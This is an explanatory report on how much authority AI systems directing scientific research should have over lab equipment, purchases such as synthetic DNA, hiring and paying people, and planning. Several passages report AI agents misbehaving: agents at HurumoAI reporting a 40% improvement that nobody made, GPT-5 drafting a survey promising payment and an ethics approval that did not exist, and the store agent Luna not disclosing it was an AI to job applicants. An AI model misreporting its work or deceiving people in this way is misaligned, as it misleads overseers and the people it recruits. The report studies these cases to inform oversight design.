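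Broader access to lab equipment doesn't necessarily give an AI more influence over the research. GPT-5 chose the contents of tens of thousands of reactions without being able to move a robot arm. AutoDNA's agents could operate a whole room of machines, but they used them to carry out a user's request. An AI that decides which experiments are worth doing mainly needs a wide choice of experiments and quick results. It needs device control when the procedure has to change, for example when a heater is busy or a tube needs a lid.

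Narrow access causes delays when the right experiment isn't among the available options. GPT-5 had to wait for staff to change the stock solutions and buy new ingredients. A laboratory like Toronto's could reserve some instrument time for samples that would spoil overnight, much as observatories hold back some hours. The researcher could approve 20 injections for ordinary use and 5 more that the agent may use only when a sample would otherwise spoil, with a message to the researcher each time. The software could enforce the limit of 5, but unless it could check the sample, it would have to rely on the agent's report that the sample was spoiling.

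## Ordering DNA, reagents and outside services

An AI with access to a well-equipped lab may still be unable to run an experiment because it lacks a reagent. The Chalmers yeast system had to limit one test to compounds in stock, and GPT-5 had to wait while Ginkgo's staff bought ingredients it had proposed. Research programs also need things the lab's instruments can't provide, such as new DNA or a measurement that only an outside company can make.

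Suppose the AI that directs a yeast laboratory wants an $80 bottle of an amino acid, a synthetic gene and a protein analysis from a contract laboratory, a company that does experiments for paying customers. Its PI could give it any of three powers:

- to propose an order, which a person then places or turns down
- to place orders itself with existing suppliers, up to a limit of, say, $2,000 a month
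- to open an account with a new supplier or contract laboratory

An AI that can only propose orders has to wait for approval, though a PI who answers quickly can keep the delay to a few hours. An AI that can place orders decides how to spend the $2,000 and can't waste more than that. Opening an account may cost nothing, but it gives the AI more power than the $2,000 does because it expands what the AI can buy. With an account at a contract laboratory, the AI could pay for an experiment that its own laboratory's software would block. A new account also usually comes with a contract, which an official has to sign at a university.

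A spending limit is probably enough control for ordering the amino acid, but it is not enough for DNA, because even a cheap DNA order can be dangerous.

### How suppliers check a DNA order

A laboratory buys synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence it wants. Most uses are beneficial, including vaccines and diagnostic tests, but a malicious buyer could use some sequences to create a pathogen. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Pálya and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks that responsible suppliers make. Sequence screening compares the order with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens. If it finds a "sequence of concern", the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many do, because research on a dangerous disease often requires DNA from the organism that causes it.

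Suppliers also check who their customers are, more closely for some orders than others. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance, from the US and UK governments, an industry consortium and the international standards body ISO. All four call for suppliers to verify every customer's identity, but to verify legitimacy only when an order contains a sequence of concern.

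The paper also describes forms from IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit in Geneva. A new customer gives a name, email address, phone number, shipping address, institution and website. The supplier looks for the name on government watchlists and checks that the email address matches the institution. For a sequence of concern, the supplier needs stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or a government ID, plus evidence of the customer's research. It also needs a description of the intended use, where customers often write only "research purposes". If the institution's biosafety officer has approved the work, the supplier does not have to judge the planned use.

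The supplier normally makes the basic identity check only once, at the first order, so who opens the account matters more than who places later orders. If the yeast laboratory opened its account three years ago and the gene the AI orders raises no flag, the supplier may ship it without contacting anyone.

### What the 2026 US policy requires

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy these materials from "Adherent Suppliers". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarizes the suppliers' duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides,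 the letters of a DNA sequence, using a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check who is buying, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the laboratory. An AI research director that controls one could make DNA without ordering it from anyone. Under the policy, a machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only to new machines, and that it encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange those already in laboratories (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

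A researcher who violates the screening policy can lose their funding and up to five years of eligibility for more, and the violation can count against the whole institution. A university therefore has a strong reason to find out whether an AI is buying DNA. The government will publish a list of Adherent Suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), so the university could automate part of the control by having its purchasing software block DNA orders to any other supplier, even when an AI requests them.

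The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This is a large gap for AI-run research because companies are building some of the best-funded automated laboratories. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Lila Sciences, has raised roughly half a billion dollars. A company that takes no federal research money may buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Separate US laws on certain toxins and exports apply regardless of funding.

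Suppliers with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening by law. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Even the current policy may be hard to carry out, because NIST's part in it depends on available funding.

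The policy does not apply abroad, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says that Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of the companies that provide DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Sentinel Bio also wants buying to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers.

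### Who the customer is when an AI places the order

No rule or standard appears to settle who the customer is when an AI places the order. The 2024 framework that the new policy replaces defined a customer as an "individual or entity (such as an institution)" that orders or requests the DNA, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Customers*. Under that definition, the university would be a customer even if an AI filled in the order. But the framework also told suppliers to confirm that the person placing the order belonged to a legitimate institution and had a legitimate need. An AI has no passport to check, and searching a watchlist for its name would be meaningless.

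When an AI places an order, the most natural view is that the university and the named account holder are the customers and the AI is software they use. Suppliers already deal with a similar situation. One person often orders for a whole laboratory, so the buyer a supplier has vetted may not be the person who uses the DNA, as Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*. When a university's purchasing officer places the order, the IBBIS form requires a second contact at the institution. The same form could cover an AI's order, with a scientist as the second contact.

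A purchasing officer passes on a request from a scientist who wants the DNA for a reason, and the supplier can telephone that scientist. But if an AI both chose the gene and ordered it, the scientist named on the form may never have heard of the gene and be unable to answer the supplier's questions, even if the supplier has verified the scientist's identity. To prevent this, the laboratory could require the named scientist to read each flagged order before the AI submits it. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the US government's 2023 guidance similarly recommended that human buyers declare sequences of concern themselves and send evidence of their legitimacy in advance.

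Suppliers may also soon use AI to verify customers. Carter and colleagues cite Acelas and colleagues' finding that leading AI models with access to publication and sanctions databases can match human experts at this task for about a tenth of the cost. One AI could then approve another AI's order based on a scientist's publications, without the scientist being involved.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that each agent carry a digital credential that identifies the person or organization responsible for it and lists what it may do. The seller's software would check the credential and either refuse a request outside that list or refer it to the customer. A supplier could then distinguish an AI that may buy $2,000 of reagents from one that may also order genes. The credential would not show whether an authorized purchase was wise.

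Cloud laboratories make the question harder because their customers can order the experiment along with the DNA. The 2024 framework explicitly counted them among the providers with screening duties, but those duties cover the DNA, not everything a customer might do with it. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish arms control institute, describes them as a new kind of business that is difficult to fit into export controls. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues write that capable AI models and remotely accessible laboratories together raise misuse concerns that existing policy does not address. A forum post, *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, recommends that these laboratories screen the requested procedures as well as the DNA, and check that end users are legitimate. No published cloud-laboratory policy seems to define which person counts as the end user when the user is an AI.

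### Whether an experiment should be done

The simulations at AutoDNA, the Shanghai laboratory, check whether a procedure will run properly, but not whether anyone should run it. An experiment with a harmful purpose may be more dangerous if it runs perfectly. In a commentary on the system, quoted by Turner, James Zou wrote that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and called for laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them.

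Turner adds that laboratories need controls on access and records of who authorized the work. He also notes that AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no cells or animals, and don't show that a novice could use the system for dangerous work. The objection is therefore more to a missing check than to what AutoDNA has done, and that check matters more as such laboratories become easier to use.

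Automation arguably makes that check easier to add. A technician at a bench can change a procedure without telling anyone or writing it down. In an automated laboratory, every transfer and heating step begins as a command that software can record or block. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that keeps such records, and proposes that an automatic reviewer pick out any procedure for making DNA or RNA and send it for screening before the machines start. Limiting what an agent can do makes inspection easier still. The Toronto agent could use only approved methods within an approved campaign, so a reviewer would need only a few minutes to read the full range of what it might do.

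A log records that a robot moved liquid from a bottle, but not what the bottle contained if a person filled it by hand. It also can't prevent a mistake unless a person or another program reads it in time, so logging doesn't replace screening.

In the United States, the duty to ask whether an experiment should happen applies unevenly. A July 2026 federal policy holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk life sciences research (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). But no single federal law with enforceable penalties covers biosafety and biosecurity, apart from a program for certain dangerous agents and toxins (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*).

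### More experiments, more accidents

Most of these controls are meant to stop people who intend harm. In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026), Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that policymakers should pay more attention to accidents. They expect AI to speed up biological work, increase the amount of it, and lead more people to attempt it, including hobbyists and people in poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. Laboratory accidents are frequent and usually minor, whereas misuse is rarer and often more severe.

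Suppose one experiment in 10,000 ends in a spill. A laboratory that does 1,000 experiments a year can expect one spill every ten years. If an AI raises that to 20,000 experiments a year, the laboratory can expect two spills a year, even though nobody intends harm and each experiment is as safe as before. Automation might also make each experiment safer, since robots don't get tired, but the accident rate per experiment would have to fall twentyfold to cancel out the growth.

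Customer checks do little about this, because the customer is a legitimate scientist. Sudarshan and Hersman instead propose a registry of accidents and near misses, and containment standards for self-driving laboratories that include conditions under which an experiment must stop for review. For purchasing, their argument suggests limiting the quantity of hazardous material on the premises as well as spending on it. Otherwise, an AI with a cheap supplier and a large budget could order material faster than the staff can store it safely.

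### Which orders need a person

Requiring a human signature on every order would waste time on routine items such as pipette tips. The draft biosafety policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend oversight of research to all biohazards, reduce administrative requirements for low-risk work and strengthen the committees that review the rest. A laboratory could similarly divide its AI's purchases by risk.

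| Order | Approval | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, non-hazardous supplies from existing suppliers | As a class | A spending limit caps the damage |
| Unflagged DNA for an approved project, from a supplier that screens | As a class | The supplier checks every sequence of 50 or more nucleotides |
| Routine analysis of the laboratory's own samples | As a class | An existing contract fixes what the company will do |
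| DNA with a sequence of concern | A named person each time | The supplier needs someone who can explain the use |
| Material that needs a permit or export license | A named person each time | Somebody must answer for compliance |
| A new supplier or contract laboratory | A named person each time | Identity checks and contracts happen here |
| A new kind of experiment at an outside laboratory | A named person each time | Somebody must judge whether to do it |
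| A benchtop synthesizer | A named person each time | It replaces many later orders |

The approval for unflagged DNA depends on the supplier's screening, so a private laboratory that wants the same arrangement should use suppliers on the government's list, even though no rule requires it. The laboratory should also review all its AI's DNA orders together, since each supplier sees only the orders it receives. Seltzer and colleagues propose a network in which suppliers would share this information, but a laboratory already has a complete record of its own orders.

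Waiting for a person's approval slows an experiment less when the AI is placing an order than when it is running an instrument. A synthetic gene usually takes days or longer to arrive, so a scientist who approves a flagged order the next morning delays the experiment only slightly.

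## Directing and hiring people

When the synthetic gene arrives, somebody has to unpack it, put it into yeast and load the plates. An AI research director depends on people for work like this, and it can have more or less authority over them. Suppose the AI that directs the yeast laboratory works with a human technician. Its PI could let it do any of these things:

- request a task, such as thawing a strain by noon
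- set priorities, by deciding that the strain comes before another project's plates
- judge work, by rejecting a plate that looks contaminated
- pay for a single task, such as $40 to a freelancer who photographs yeast colonies
- choose whom to hire as the next technician
- dismiss the technician

People can affect what a technician does this week through requests, priorities and judgments without being able to decide whether the technician has a job, which takes the power to hire and dismiss. People often hold some of these powers without the others. For example, a postdoctoral researcher may direct a technician every day but have no say in the technician's contract.

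### Instructions at the bench

LabOS, a system from researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other institutions, directs people without employing them. The person at the bench wears smart glasses that send video to an AI model, which checks each action, points out mistakes and guides the person through the next step. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI scientist updates* (2026), the largest version of the model was more than 90% accurate at detecting errors in a new set of laboratory videos. LabOS also helps decide what to study. Its agents proposed the protein CEACAM6 as a target for helping immune cells attack tumors, and a laboratory test on cells supported the idea.

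A technician guided by an AI through smart glasses still has the same employer, and can take the glasses off and ask the PI whether a step makes sense. That freedom matters because the model will sometimes be wrong. If it flagged only 5% of correct actions as mistakes, a 60-step protocol would still produce about three false alarms.

An AI that directs research needs to be able to request tasks from staff. GPT-5 could not have improved its protein recipes at Ginkgo if staff had ignored its notes about the stock solutions. Letting the AI set priorities is more complicated because a technician usually works on several projects. The PI could give the AI ten hours of the technician's time each week and let it choose the order of tasks within those hours. An AI that could put its own work ahead of everyone else's could take up all of the technician's time.

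An AI that sets priorities also has to remember them. The journalist Evan Ratliff started a company, HurumoAI, with AI agents in nearly every job, and hired a human intern named Julia to see how a person would respond to an AI supervisor. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the agents often gave Julia tasks and then forgot about them. One agent sent her 11 messages in a minute, repeatedly asking how she was and how the work was going. Another gave Ratliff a detailed report of a 40% improvement in the app's performance, although nobody had done any development work.

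Julia said she felt less judged by the agents than she would have by human colleagues, and more comfortable sharing ideas with them, though she was only one intern at one small company. Still, forgotten tasks would waste a lot of work in a laboratory, where a technician might spend two days growing cells for an experiment that the AI no longer remembers planning. A shared task list would help if the AI had to read it before giving new instructions and the technician could see it too.

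### Judging a person's work

An AI has to judge whether the data are usable before it can interpret an experiment, and this means judging some of the technician's work. The Toronto agent did this when it flagged two wells as possible failed transfers. But rejecting a plate is different from rating the person who prepared it. The technician may know of a cause that the AI can't see in the data, such as a power cut that warmed the incubator overnight.

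Wikipedia's editors had a similar dispute over ClueBot, a program that evaluated and sometimes reversed their edits. It caught about 70% of vandalizing edits. When contributors objected to some of its decisions, its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge it, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026). A laboratory could similarly let technicians appeal the AI's decisions to the PI, and keep its assessments of plates out of staff appraisals unless a person has looked into the cause.

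### Paying people for research tasks

There is little published evidence about AI systems that recruit or pay people for research. The clearest cases come from online psychology experiments, where a study can begin and end within an hour and participants never meet the researcher.

*AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Stanford that studies why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. Its agents propose theories and pick the pairs of sequences that best distinguish between the theories. They then build a web page that asks people which sequence in each pair looks more random. They recruit participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and use the answers to revise the theories.

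The system ran nine experiments with 40 participants each. Every participant received $1 for an average of three and a half minutes, or about $17 an hour, and these payments totaled $360. Data collection took between 25 and 48 minutes per experiment, so three in a row needed less than two and a half hours. The best theory accounted for 83% of the variation that any theory could have explained, and it beat four models that the researchers had adapted from earlier work.

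The agents had wide discretion over the theories and the sequences but almost none over how they treated people. Stanford's ethics board had approved the experiments. The agents had to use a fixed template, and their instructions prohibited them from writing their own consent text. Software added the approved wording to the start of each experiment.

In an earlier project, described in *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025), an AI system designed a study of visual memory and prepared a complete draft of it on Prolific. The researchers checked the draft and launched the study by hand, although the software could have launched it with a single command. Two of them were available to handle messages from participants. The study had 288 participants, who received about $4,500 in total, while the AI's work cost about $114 per study.

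The system then designed two more studies and calculated that one needed 566 participants. Both reused data from the first study, which had usable results from only 277 people. At the first study's rate of about $16 per person, 566 new participants would have cost about $8,800. An AI with authority over that money could have recruited them, but so could a person who read the calculation and approved the spending. In this kind of research, the AI gains most from being able to start a new round quickly within an approved budget.

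AI agents with no budget have also tried to recruit people. AI Digest, which runs public demonstrations of AI, gave six models from 2025 their own computers and told them to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes how Claude Opus 4.1 planned an experiment with 90 conditions and 126 participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented rooms, staff and time slots for the sessions. GPT-5 wrote a survey that promised payment and referred to an ethics review board, neither of which existed.

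GPT-5's survey reached no participants. The agents' plans would have misled people about money, confidentiality and ethics approval, so the organizers stepped in and suggested a simpler design. The agents recruited 39 people in 30 hours over two weeks, mainly through emails and a Twitter post. But they had left the experimental condition out of the survey, so they couldn't use the results to answer their question about how much people trust AI recommendations.

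Newer models would probably do better, but AUTO-PSYCH also had an easier task, since people had already supplied the money, the ethics approval and the template. An AI that sends a recruitment message makes a promise on the laboratory's behalf, so it is safest if software lets the AI promise only what the laboratory has already provided. A platform that holds the payment in advance can prevent false promises of money, but it can't verify that an ethics board exists.

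### Task marketplaces and research subjects

An AI can also pay people for physical work. Software can search for workers, book them and pay them from a digital wallet on RentAHuman, an online marketplace, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Typical jobs include picking up packages and taking photographs. The platform counts more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), but sign-ups don't show how much work AI agents commission. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks on the site and found that 99 came through channels meant for software.

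None of these accounts describes a research project, but an AI that studies street trees, for example, could pay people in forty cities to photograph leaves. This would be much faster than hiring a field assistant in each city.

Whether hiring someone requires ethics review depends on what the AI asks them to do. A person paid $5 to photograph a tree is a worker, but a person paid $5 to say which of two photographs looks sadder is probably a research subject. Under US federal rules, people become research subjects when an investigator studies information obtained by interacting with them. Both jobs could appear on the same website with the same payment, so a spending limit wouldn't distinguish between them. A laboratory could let its AI buy photographs without review but require an approved protocol before it asks anybody about themselves.

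### An AI that hired and dismissed shop staff

No laboratory is known to have let an AI hire or dismiss its research staff, so the most detailed evidence comes from a store. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and the use of a building in San Francisco, and told it to open a profitable store. Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff.

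Luna hired quickly, offering some applicants a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless asked, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna said that mentioning this in the advertisement would probably put off good applicants. Some of its choices were poor, such as picking a painter in Afghanistan to paint the storefront.

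Luna was slow to dismiss anyone. It wrote a policy that three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would lead to a formal warning, but then lost track of the policy. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was right for the job. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

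Andon Labs said this was the first time it knew of that an AI boss had fired a human employee. But an agent at Ratliff's company had already fired Julia by voicemail, and then messaged her as if she still worked there. Neither AI competently handled the whole process of noticing a problem, applying its own rules and dismissing the employee.

That may change. Andon Labs gave the same situation to other models and found that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated more. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human manager would have acted much earlier. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that he also worried that companies are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly.

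When two doctors tried to buy something at the shop, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had given the staff permission. The doctors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks to buy two mugs. In a laboratory, a sample could spoil in front of a technician if only the AI may authorize moving it to the freezer. Technicians need standing permission to protect samples and equipment when the AI doesn't answer.

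### Who can be the employer

Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works in Luna's shop, because an AI is not a legal person in the United States or the European Union and can't be a party to an employment contract. The company also employs the staff of its café in Sweden, where an AI also did the hiring. The café passed an inspection by the Swedish labor authorities, Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. A university would likewise remain the employer in its laboratories and would be responsible for any hiring decision it left to an AI.

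Software companies may also have to answer for such decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man over forty sued the maker of a hiring platform after employers that used it rejected more than a hundred of his applications. He alleged that the platform's AI screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in a University of Miami law review, reports that the court let the claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. In doing so, the court did not decide whether the tools discriminated.

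The EU's AI Act sets rules for the AI itself. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used to recruit or select staff, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or allocate tasks based on a worker's behavior or personal traits. An AI that gave all the delicate work to the technician with the fewest recorded errors would probably count as high-risk, while one that assigned the thawing of a strain to whichever technician was free probably would not.

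Companies that supply high-risk systems and organizations that use them both have duties covering risk management, data governance and human oversight. Legislators have postponed these duties for employment uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). An AI that interviewed applicants in Europe as Luna did in San Francisco would therefore already risk breaking the law.

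The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A laboratory might argue that this exemption covers its AI research director, but the argument would be weak if the system also screens job applicants.

### How many people a laboratory will need

How much hiring authority matters depends partly on whether AI-directed laboratories will employ many people. In *AI and the Research Team* (2026), the economist Johan Fourie models a laboratory as one leader, who supplies judgment, plus an amount of execution, such as writing code and running experiments. In this model, AI takes over some tasks, which reduces the need for staff, but it also makes each project cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more projects and needs more people for the remaining tasks.

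In the model, a leader with ability *C* who uses an amount of execution *X* produces *C*^(1−β)*X*^β. The number β is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of execution adds less than the last. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the tasks, and each task costs *r* times as much as it would if a person did it. The laboratory then chooses the scale that gives it the most output after costs. Relative to its starting size, its staff is

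(1 − *s*) / (1 − (1 − *r*)*s*)^(1/(1−β)).

The table uses Fourie's benchmark values, β = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, for a laboratory that starts with four staff besides the leader. The last column applies the same costs to a laboratory with a fixed budget for execution, a case Fourie doesn't model.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Staff in Fourie's model | Staff with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 |
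| 50% | 9 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 25 | 2.1 |
| 93% | 26 (the peak) | 1.7 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Fourie's staff numbers rise this much because the laboratory can increase its spending. At 90% automation, it spends about 12 times as much on execution as it did at the start. A company might do that if the results were valuable enough, but a university laboratory with a fixed grant could not, and its staff would shrink from the beginning.

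The model also predicts large differences between fields. With the same values, if more than about 7% of the tasks will always need a person, staff numbers rise toward a limit and never fall. By Fourie's measure, which is based on how much physical work the published papers involved, algebra and theoretical computer science are below that threshold and organic chemistry is far above it. Better laboratory robots could move chemistry closer to the threshold, though the model treats the human share as fixed.

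For work that AI could do entirely, Fourie's median forecast puts the peak in early 2027 if laboratories adopt AI immediately, and in mid-2028 with realistic delays. Both forecasts assume that adoption eventually reaches 100% of tasks. If it levels off between 80% and 100%, only about half of the simulations have a peak. Publication records through 2025 show no detectable effect of AI on team size, but research use of coding agents began to grow rapidly only at the end of that year, so these records are too early to test the forecast.

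If the model is roughly right, an AI that directs mathematics research may soon have few people to manage, while one that directs a well-funded chemistry program could manage more people each year.

### Whether the AI should choose the staff

The best argument for letting an AI hire is that it may know exactly which skills the research needs next. Suppose the yeast laboratory's results point to damage in the cell membrane, and the next experiments need an electron microscopist. The AI has planned those experiments in detail, so it could write the advertisement that afternoon and interview two hundred applicants by the next day, whereas a PI might take weeks to understand the new plan and find time for interviews.

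But interviews are only part of the delay. The microscopist may have to give notice at another job, move to a new city or wait for a visa, and the university has to sign the contract, so the start date may not change if the PI spends three days meeting the AI's preferred candidates.

A fast-changing plan is also a reason to avoid hiring. A microscopist's contract might last two years, while the AI's plan could move on from membranes after a month. The AI would do better to buy a week at a microscopy center, pay a freelancer or ask the PI to have a technician trained. For this it needs a budget for short pieces of skilled work and access to suppliers the laboratory has already approved, but not the power to hire employees. Nobody seems to have compared a laboratory where an AI hires the staff with one where a person does, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

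Alternatively, the AI could specify the role and a person could make the appointment. The AI would describe the experiments, list the skills they require and design a practical test, such as preparing a yeast sample for the microscope. It could also recommend candidates. If its shortlist has only one acceptable candidate, the AI has effectively made the choice, so the PI should also look at some of the applications the AI rejected.

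The case for letting an AI dismiss people is much weaker. If a technician's plates are unreliable, the AI can protect the research by asking the PI to assign somebody else, without ending the technician's employment. Luna's failures also suggest that an AI may apply its own rules inconsistently.

The power to hire and dismiss people also affects whether they will challenge the AI. An AI that could dismiss a technician for refusing to load a plate could use dismissal to get rid of the objection. An AI that could only hire might suppress objections more slowly, by choosing applicants who seem unlikely to argue. The PI should therefore hear a technician's objection before the AI finds someone else to load the plate.

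## Which planning decisions people keep, and the evidence for it

A PI who keeps control of the budget, equipment and staff can still leave the planning to an AI. Planning involves several decisions, and laboratories don't treat them all alike.

| Decision | Example in the yeast laboratory | Who usually makes it now |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Make yeast that survives in acid | People |
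| Choosing the question | Which genes protect the cell membrane from acid? | People, often from options an AI proposes |
| Choosing the next experiment | Grow strain 14 in stronger acid | Increasingly AI, within limits that people set |
| Judging the result | Is the slow growth real, or is the plate contaminated? | AI first, with people checking |
| Stopping or publishing | Drop the gene, or write the paper | An AI or a fixed rule often ends a search; people approve publication |

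### Who decided what in one AI project

In *Atria Dawn*, Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) analyzed 769 records of tasks from the development of their own language model, along with the logs of the AI agents that helped. The records came from 56 people. People made the final choice on 93.4% of goals, 85.5% of methods and 81.9% of the criteria for accepting a result.

The agents had more influence over the options people chose from. In 55.4% of decisions about methods, a person selected an option that an agent had proposed. This happened in only 16.9% of decisions about goals, and most of the agents' proposals were variations on a direction that a researcher had already set.

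People also helped restart most of the tasks that got stuck. Of 588 tasks that ran into a difficulty, 76% resumed after a person stepped in and 23% after the agent recovered by itself. The person usually explained something the agent didn't know, diagnosed the problem or changed the method. A person took over the work in only 0.7% of cases.

These are the participants' own accounts of a single project. They show that people made the final choice, but not whether people's judgment was better. People may have kept that choice only because it was their assigned role.

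### Choosing the goal

No published experiment seems to compare an AI's choice of research goals with a person's. The tests of AI planning described below all start from goals that people chose.

It would be hard to score people against AI on how well they choose research goals. An experiment can show which of two researchers finds acid-tolerant yeast sooner, but whether that yeast matters more than a malaria drug depends on what people value. The case for leaving goals to people therefore doesn't require AI to be a poor researcher.

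People tend to choose the research topic even in systems that automate nearly everything else. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has worked on projects in more than ten scientific fields. A person normally starts a project by giving the system a few papers and one to three paragraphs about a topic. AI agents then develop the ideas, run the experiments and write the paper. An optional tool looks for topics on blogs and social media, but a scientist reviews its suggestions before work begins. Sun and colleagues say that without a person to supply a direction, the system drifts toward whatever is easiest to measure.

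### Choosing the question

Choosing a research question includes checking that it can be answered with the available data. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for economics research in which an AI proposes questions and a person picks one. When the AI could see what the dataset contained, 69 of its 79 questions were feasible (87%). When it saw only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field, 34 of 82 were feasible (41%). The improvement came before anyone picked a question, so it is evidence for giving the AI better information, not for human selection.

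Deciding which feasible question is worth the effort is harder. AI reviewers in Agon gave low scores to ideas that would probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. The agent that revised the ideas then accepted the criticism without checking it. In one case, a reviewer that had read only a paper's abstract wrongly claimed that the paper already covered the idea. Several rounds of revision to avoid this nonexistent overlap turned the idea into a safe and uninteresting proposal. Sun and colleagues now make reviewers score an idea's likelihood of success separately from its impact, but still list scientific taste among the things the system lacks.

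Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured this kind of judgment with AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

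Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and small differences between models could be due to chance.

The test favors people in some ways. The researchers could discuss a proposal and change their minds, while each model judged alone. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each proposal followed it. The test also treats the researchers' preference as the right answer, so a model that disagreed with them could have been right about which project would succeed.

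A comparison based on results came out very differently. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and benchmarks measured the improvement.

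For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these problems spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 that the agents tried. The contest therefore partly measured the advantage of many attempts, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

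Another experiment tested whether agents do better when a researcher gives them a direction. In 30 runs, the agents had to begin with a researcher's idea, though they could abandon it after a fair try. In another 30 runs, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

This is the best evidence so far that an AI can choose a line of research as well as an experienced person can. But the conditions were unusually favorable. People had picked the problems and the benchmarks, and an agent could find out in half an hour that a direction was bad. When trials are that quick, the first direction hardly matters. A yeast laboratory that needs six months to test a question would lose much more by starting in the wrong direction.

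### Choosing the next experiment

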